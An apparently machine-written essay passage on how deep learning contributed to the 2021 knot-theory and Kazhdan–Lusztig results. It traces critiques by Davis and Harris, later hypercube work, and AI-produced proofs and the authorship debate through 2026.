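In Davis's own description, deep learning mainly marks many conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. This doesn't fit the projects very well. The team did reject many conjectures, but by finding counterexamples. A network's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that a conjecture is false.

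Davis came closer at the end of his review, where he wrote that the models indicated to the mathematicians which features seemed important. Even that guidance was provisional, because the three-input network didn't use the injectivity radius, which the mathematicians later needed for their theorem.

### The comments of 2022

After the Fields Medal Symposium, Harris asked participants for their reactions and published nine in Silicon Reckoner. Davis wrote that the work was of "the same flavor" as decades of experimental mathematics, and credited Andrew Granville with the point. Davis considered machine learning a new and interesting tool for that tradition, but didn't think anyone could yet call it a game-changer.

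Granville completely disagreed with a remark that many mathematicians would class Williamson's work as computer science. He had edited the journal *Mathematics of Computation* for many years and found the job mostly boring, because so many people sent in calculations without trying to understand the mathematics behind them. He thought Williamson had tried to understand it. In his view, DeepMind's system was limited in what it could calculate "until Williamson made it flower", and Williamson had used a wider range of examples to develop a theory.

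One of Granville's precedents closely resembles the 2021 work. In a famous paper on number theory, Ribet credited Lehmer's calculations with identifying the links that Ribet then had to explain himself.

Williamson then voiced "complete agreement" with both men's 2022 comments. He was not endorsing every line of Davis's review, so this doesn't mean he thought deep learning was unnecessary for the knot result. But he endorsed the message that the method wasn't revolutionary, or not yet, even though he had more to gain than almost anyone from the idea that it was.

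Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who studies mathematics, said in the same issue of Silicon Reckoner that the insight mathematicians care about is quite different from what existing techniques for interpreting machine learning offer. Ochigame hoped for techniques designed to provide that insight.

### What happened to the hypercubes?

Davis worried that the representation theory result might be a one-off, as successes in AI often are. The method's future was uncertain, but other mathematicians took up the hypercube idea.

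In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved that every hypercube decomposition of an interval starting at the identity permutation gives the right Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. The 2021 team had conjectured this for all intervals, and this was the first non-trivial class for which anyone had proved it. Mathematicians already knew that combinatorial invariance held for these intervals, so the result was progress on the hypercube conjecture but not on invariance. Barkley and Gaetz also adapted hypercubes to prove invariance for a larger class, the elementary intervals.

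In *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, Esposito and Marietti (2024) defined a kind of decomposition they called "amazing" and used it to state another conjecture that would imply invariance for symmetric groups. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) reports that a conjecture of this kind holds for the standard decompositions, which come from the labels as in the 2021 theorem, and describes the hypercube approach as "very promising".

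Mathematicians have approached the problem through flipclasses as well as hypercubes. If a path of arrows through an interval takes two steps from one dot to another, there is a matching detour through a different dot, like the other side of a diamond. Swapping one for the other is called a flip, and a flipclass is the set of all paths reachable from a given path by flips. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups*, Esposito, Marietti and Stella (2025) used flipclasses to study the R̃-polynomials, a related family for which invariance is an equivalent problem. For symmetric groups, they proved that the unlabelled interval determines every coefficient up to that of q⁷.

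In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (January 2026), Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved that the interval determines the coefficient of q in all Coxeter groups. Lusztig and Dyer had made the conjecture for this family of reflection groups, which includes the symmetric groups.

Then, in October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved the combinatorial invariance conjecture. OpenAI released the proof with many others on 6 October, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among 37 groups of results in combinatorics. The average result in the collection took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

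So the invariance conjecture is no longer open, but that doesn't complete the 2021 programme. The hypercube conjecture implies invariance, but not the other way round, so proving invariance needn't settle it. The existence of a proof also doesn't show that hypercubes contributed to it. The flip version of the conjecture, which is stronger than invariance for the groups it covers, was still unsettled in November (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026, *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*).

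Their paper also contains a good example of AI supplying an idea in a way that the networks of 2021 did not. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, worked in parallel and suggested the statement and proof of one of the paper's theorems. They also suggested the formula behind another theorem but didn't prove it, and their sketch of a weaker result helped the mathematicians find a proof.

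Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) have since automated the 2021 method. In *PatternMiner*, a language model generates data, trains small models, interprets them, proposes conjectures and looks for counterexamples. They consider the hands-on version labour-intensive and limited in how far it can get beyond simple patterns. Some of their small models were linear formulas or decision trees, the sort that Davis might have recommended for the knots.

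On combinatorial invariance, PatternMiner proved restrictions on how the conjecture could fail for intervals of length 13, the shortest length still in doubt. OpenAI's proof soon made this redundant. A more lasting result may be a controlled comparison in which evidence from intervening on a model's internals led to mathematical rules that generalised better. This gives some support for examining models' internals as well as their accuracy. But on another of the system's problems, features extracted by a popular interpretation technique predicted no better than random combinations of the same internal values.

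### How far the models guided each project

For the knots, the model helped to show that a pattern existed and reduced the search to three numbers. This was useful, but a scatter plot could reveal part of the pattern, and a far smaller model would probably have found the rest. The mathematicians supplied the idea of combining the numbers into a slope. Davis's criticism is mostly right here, though it's easier to see that the problem was simple now that someone has solved it.

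The Kazhdan–Lusztig work supports the paper's title better. Mathematicians already suspected that the graph determined the polynomial, so a network that could partly predict the polynomial from the graph was only mildly encouraging. The hint about where to look was more useful. No simple statistical test would obviously have produced it, and it led to a construction that specialists were still developing five years later. Williamson had to supply that construction himself, and he might have found it without the hint, although nobody had in almost 40 years.

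## What have Williamson and Harris said since?

Three days after Harris's post, Williamson described the project to a general audience in The Next Web's *Human intuition and machine reasoning* (2021). He wrote that computers usually couldn't help him develop intuition or suggest a line of attack, so he and DeepMind asked whether deep learning could. He reported that it did: "Remarkably, for me, the model was providing intuition!" The idea went back to a 2018 conversation over coffee with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, when Williamson was in London to join the Royal Society as a Fellow.

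By intuition he meant something like a chess grandmaster's sense that an opponent is in trouble, which takes thousands of hours to develop and which nobody can fully explain. The network arguably had this kind of intuition, since it predicted Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials well and nobody could tell how. It's less clear that the network passed any intuition on to the team, since Williamson described what they got from "peeking under the hood" as a clue.

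After the Fields Medal Symposium of October 2022, Williamson praised Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, for asking what mathematicians want to happen. He also wrote there, "We have some power over this, and we shouldn't forget that."

Williamson had long felt that some mathematicians were needlessly dismissive of computation. At the symposium he learned the term "boundary formation", for the way a discipline walls itself off, and it consoled him to think that this dismissiveness came from insecurity about status rather than a judgement of depth. He doesn't seem to have had Harris in mind, and the diagnosis wouldn't fit Harris well, because his complaints are mostly about who controls the technology and how people talk about it. Williamson was amused that a concept like this, so useful after a single hearing, was beyond the AI of the time.

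### Williamson's advice to mathematicians

In the abstract of a February talk, *What can the working mathematician expect from deep learning?*, Williamson (2023) called the effect on mathematics so far "modest at best". He used "modest" again in his survey that spring, and added that he still found it possible but hard to use deep learning in his own research. He also complained of "a lot of hype". The survey covers networks that mathematicians can train themselves. He deliberately left out large language models such as ChatGPT, whose effect on mathematics he thought difficult to predict.

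Much of the survey is practical. Williamson recommends problems in which a small change to the input rarely changes the answer, as in recognising a photograph. The classic example of a problem that fails this test is parity, such as whether a string of ten 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so having seen a very similar string doesn't help. A plain network trained on a tenth of the 1,024 strings doesn't reliably get the rest right. Many simple functions in pure mathematics are like this. Williamson and two colleagues tried, with little success, to teach a network the Möbius function, which depends on whether a whole number has an odd or an even number of prime factors (and is 0 if a prime divides the number twice).

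Williamson also advises mathematicians to consider deep learning when the difficulty comes from the number of inputs, and not when the function is complicated. He doesn't apply this rule to the knot project, but the project was a poor candidate by that standard because its network had at most 30 inputs. Davis had made much the same complaint.

His best example concerns the format of the data. The permutation 231 has a "right descent" at the second position, because the 3 is followed by a smaller number. It also has a "left descent" at 1, because the 2 appears before the 1. The left descents of a permutation are just the right descents of its inverse. Yet when Williamson and his colleagues fed a network permutations of 35 objects written as lists, it learned to find right descents within seconds but hardly ever got the left descents right, even after long training. Writing each permutation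 as a square grid of 0s and 1s removed the difference. So a network may fail because of the format of its data, which is another reason not to treat a failure as evidence against a conjecture.

The Kazhdan–Lusztig problem looked more promising to him because it involves getting a simple polynomial from a complicated graph, much like looking at a photograph and judging "it's a cat". He reported an accuracy of about 98% after less than a day of training on roughly 20,000 graphs, and called this reasonable evidence that the polynomial can somehow be guessed from the graph. Finding the formula then took "considerable work". In a footnote he added that the plain version of saliency is apparently "very brittle" in real-world applications. He hoped to see more examples of saliency leading to conjectures and theorems, but gave only the two from 2021.

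The mathematician Adam Wagner's search for counterexamples also impressed Williamson. Wagner had a network build graphs by accepting or rejecting possible edges one at a time. A program scored each graph by how close it came to disproving a conjecture, and the network trained on the best tenth or so before trying again. Eventually it built a graph with 19 vertices that disproved a conjecture about eigenvalues. A network can be useful for this task even if it is wrong most of the time, because anyone can check a counterexample.

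In his conclusion, Williamson wrote that applications so far suggested deep learning is most useful in the more intuitive parts of mathematics: spotting patterns, deciding where counterexamples might lie and choosing which part of a calculation to do next. This is still a claim about intuition, but it is more careful than his 2021 claim and uses the word in something close to its weaker sense, a hunch about what to try.

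That June he spoke at a workshop in Washington, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) summarises. He warned mathematicians about the "hype machine" and said that neural networks are hard to interpret, a serious drawback for people who want to understand. When an experiment fails, he said, it can be unclear whether the idea or the implementation was wrong. He recommended working with deep learning specialists, though he estimated that he and his DeepMind collaborators had needed a year to find a common language.

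In the discussion, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that people choose problems partly by whether they believe they can solve them, so new tools would change which problems they pursue. Williamson agreed. Harris had argued similarly in 2021 that mechanization changes the goals of mathematics as well as the means, but he was much more worried about it.

### Harris grades the workshop

Harris watched all three days of the workshop and wrote about it in a series of posts called "(My) shallow thoughts about deep learning". He graded the presentations on five criteria: context, access, externalities, democracy and "cluefulness". Context meant attention to the motives of governments and companies, including their tendency to exaggerate developments to attract investment. He gave the mathematicians low marks on all five and the computer scientists much higher marks. Harris complained that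 most of the mathematicians had treated AI like the weather, as something that was happening to them.

Williamson was one of those mathematicians, but the complaint isn't quite fair to his talk. He said that mathematicians and computer scientists should help steer AI deliberately and carefully, and he referred his audience to the symposium that he and Harris had both attended. But he apparently said little about who owned the technology or what they wanted from it, which is what Harris was listening for.

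In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, written in December 2024, Harris noted that the American Mathematical Society had made AI the "official theme" of the January 2025 Joint Mathematics Meetings, the profession's main annual conference in the United States. His own presentation there was titled "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" Judging by the title of a May 2025 post, "Quanta disappoints yet again", his opinion of the press hadn't improved.

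Harris did start to engage with what the machines could do, and between April and July 2025 he published his own benchmark, a list of mathematical questions. In *More thoughts on benchmarks* he said he had been thinking about a few of the problems himself, and promised to replace any that were solved before the following year's deadline, though he thought that unlikely. In his first post he had promised not to predict whether machines would take over. He didn't quite make a prediction by publishing a benchmark, but he did invite people to judge the matter by results.

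### Williamson in January 2026

Williamson lectured at the Joint Mathematics Meetings a year after Harris. His slides listed two weeks, two months and seven months beside the three steps of the Kazhdan–Lusztig work, so the two weeks presumably cover the training. That is much longer than the "less than a day" in his survey or the "few days" he mentioned in Washington, but it may also include preparing the data and trying different networks. If the stages followed one another, the training took about a twentieth of the nine and a half months, and the team spent the rest interpreting the trained network and turning what they found into mathematics.

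He also had a newer result about Bruhat graphs, on how large a hypercube one can find inside the Bruhat order on permutations of n objects. For n = 3, the diamond from 213 up to 321 is a hypercube of dimension 2. The collaborators used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to write programs and searches for ones that score better. They asked it for Python programs that would produce two permutations, a top and a bottom, rather than for the two permutations themselves for one particular n.

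AlphaEvolve found a construction overnight. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it had a simple description when n is a power of 2. He, Williamson, Wagner and three others proved that it gives hypercubes whose dimension grows at least as fast as a constant times n log n. An easy construction, which starts from the identity and uses each of the n − 1 swaps of neighbouring positions once, gives a hypercube of dimension only n − 1.

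AlphaEvolve contributed more here than the network had in 2021. The network highlighted some arrows, and Williamson had to invent the formula. AlphaEvolve produced the construction itself, and the mathematicians had to recognise what it was and prove that it worked. Williamson warned his audience that "this experience was unusual". AlphaEvolve typically does reasonably well for one fixed n at a time, and he knew of no other case where it had found a solution for every n.

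He told the audience that it would be a mistake to react to AI only with "ignorance and fear". He said that AI for mathematics was in its infancy and that automated proof remained "a major challenge", but that industry laboratories and governments are "not primarily motivated by intellectual curiosity". He mentioned some mathematicians' concerns about industry's involvement and linked to Harris's newsletter for news of a forthcoming declaration on the subject. He called the integrity of the mathematical community one of its strongest assets.

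### "Knowledge Collapse"

In June 2026 Harris quoted that remark about curiosity in "Knowledge Collapse", an essay for the Boston Review. He introduced Williamson as a mathematician whose experiments with AI were among the first widely publicised collaborations between universities and industry. Harris did not criticise Williamson or the 2021 work. He used the warning as evidence for his own argument that companies want to "solve" mathematics because they see it as a step towards artificial general intelligence, which they want for the money.

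He also accused "serious journals like *Science* and *Nature*" of repeating industry talking points. Harris was complaining about the regular predictions that machines will soon overtake human mathematicians, not about the 2021 paper, in which Davies and colleagues made no such prediction.

In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer with five kilobytes of memory to find the pattern behind their conjecture. In the essay, Harris calls this computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics. He adds that nobody would now state a far-reaching conjecture without first testing it numerically, if a test is possible. So he had no objection in principle to the kind of work the 2021 paper reported.

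Harris still valued understanding, which he admits is hard to define. He quotes the Russian mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof "makes us wiser". Mathematicians want to know whether the prime numbers are as random as the Riemann hypothesis implies because, if there were a pattern, they would want to know the reason for it. A company might want to prove the hypothesis for prestige, but no commercial purpose requires a proof, because computers had already supplied enough confidence that the hypothesis was true.

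He also made an economic argument that was only implicit in his earlier writing. Mathematics, he says, "only makes sense as a gift economy", because a reason that isn't free to share doesn't count as mathematics. In January a firm called Handshake AI had emailed his department, offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read scientific papers. Whatever they produced would belong to the firm's client, whose name they would presumably never learn. Harris calls this alienated labour, Marx's term for work whose product belongs to somebody else. Mathematicians, by contrast, do research because they like it.

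The secrecy that had bothered Harris in 2022 now made it harder to judge results. DeepMind had presented a theorem in algebraic geometry as the completely autonomous work of its system Aletheia, but commercial secrecy and non-disclosure agreements hid the details of its training. The article introducing Aletheia had 28 authors, only a quarter of them mathematicians, and Harris wondered how much of the autonomy depended on the work of hired experts. This is a fair question about credit, but it's a weaker objection to the system's ability, since people also learn from teachers.

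The essay's title comes from a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in whose model heavy reliance on AI can destroy human knowledge in the long run. Harris thought a collapse of mathematical publishing was the more immediate danger, because referees can't check a flood of plausible papers written by machines. He argued that requiring a computer-checked version of every paper wouldn't fully solve this, because someone must still confirm that the formal version expresses the same understanding as the readable one.

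On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Harris thought it arguably less interesting than Aletheia's theorem. He attributed the attention to OpenAI's public relations and to Erdős's name, which he compared to a brand. He may be right about the publicity, but the problem was a serious test, however interesting it is in itself, because mathematicians had failed to solve it for 80 years.

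### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration that Williamson mentioned came out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025. Harris attended and worked on the text, which he calls the first code of ethics for AI and mathematics. The group that wrote it ranged from people who avoid AI entirely to people who work with industry laboratories. The declaration covers authors' rights, environmental and social costs, and military uses, and affirms that mathematicians "have a choice" about whether and how to use AI.

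More than 3,300 people and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it by the time Harris wrote *Mathematics is not rational, really!* after the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Williamson sat on the congress's panel on AI for mathematics. According to Harris, every panellist except Bogdan Georgiev of DeepMind had signed, which would include Williamson.

Harris was still frustrated. He wrote that the discussions were respectful of the declaration, but that the speakers all treated AI as a "massive exogenous force" rather than the product of decisions by a few very rich and powerful people. He had complained before about people treating AI like the weather. This time his criticism covered a panel that included the man who had praised his newsletter for asking what mathematicians want to happen.

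Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales, who led the project to formalize his own proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres, declined to sign the declaration partly because it reserves credit and responsibility for humans. They held that an AI was the legitimate author of the Erdős counterexample. Gowers argued that if an AI chose its own problems and a computer had checked its proofs, no human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* Harris answered that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, he wrote, the blocks wouldn't be its author. But he expected people to decide the question politically rather than by arguments like his, because he saw authorship as a social convention.

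The analogy with the blocks is weak, since blocks would spell out a proof only by an incredible accident, while the models were by then producing proofs regularly. Harris knew this, and later in the same post he asked why training on ordinary text should make a model good at mathematics and wondered whether logic might be embedded in human language. He no longer treated the models' ability as mainly a matter of publicity.

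Also in July, Harris wrote that he couldn't bring himself to watch a new National Academies meeting on mathematical knowledge and AI. One of the speakers came from Math Inc, a company that had used AI to finish a project mathematicians had spent years on, and Harris thought the organisers might as well have asked a bank robber to discuss banking. He also admitted to thinking up questions that interested him and that he believed current models could answer, if he could get over his moral objections to using them. Similarly, in 2022 he could imagine finishing a project with deep learning but refused to deal with Google.

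### Which objections depended on the limits of the machines?

In 2021 the networks found patterns, and people made the conjectures and proved the theorems. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major open conjectures themselves, including the combinatorial invariance conjecture in October, nine months after Williamson had called automated proof a major challenge.

Some of what Harris wrote depended on what machines couldn't yet do. The 2021 headlines that credited AI with solving a decades-old conjecture were false because people had done the decisive work and the conjecture was still open. A similar headline about OpenAI and combinatorial invariance would have been true in October 2026. Harris also relied on those limits when he expressed confidence that his benchmark problems would last the year and when he treated predictions about superhuman mathematics as industry talking points.

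His arguments about understanding and corporate influence didn't depend on it. A correct proof may not improve anyone's understanding, whether a person or a machine produced it, and a company's motives don't change when its model improves. Secrecy arguably matters more now. Davies and colleagues described their networks in enough detail for Davis to count the steps in which machine learning had helped, and other researchers later retrained much smaller models on the knot data. Mathematicians can check a proof from an unreleased OpenAI model, but they can't examine the model to see how it found the idea.
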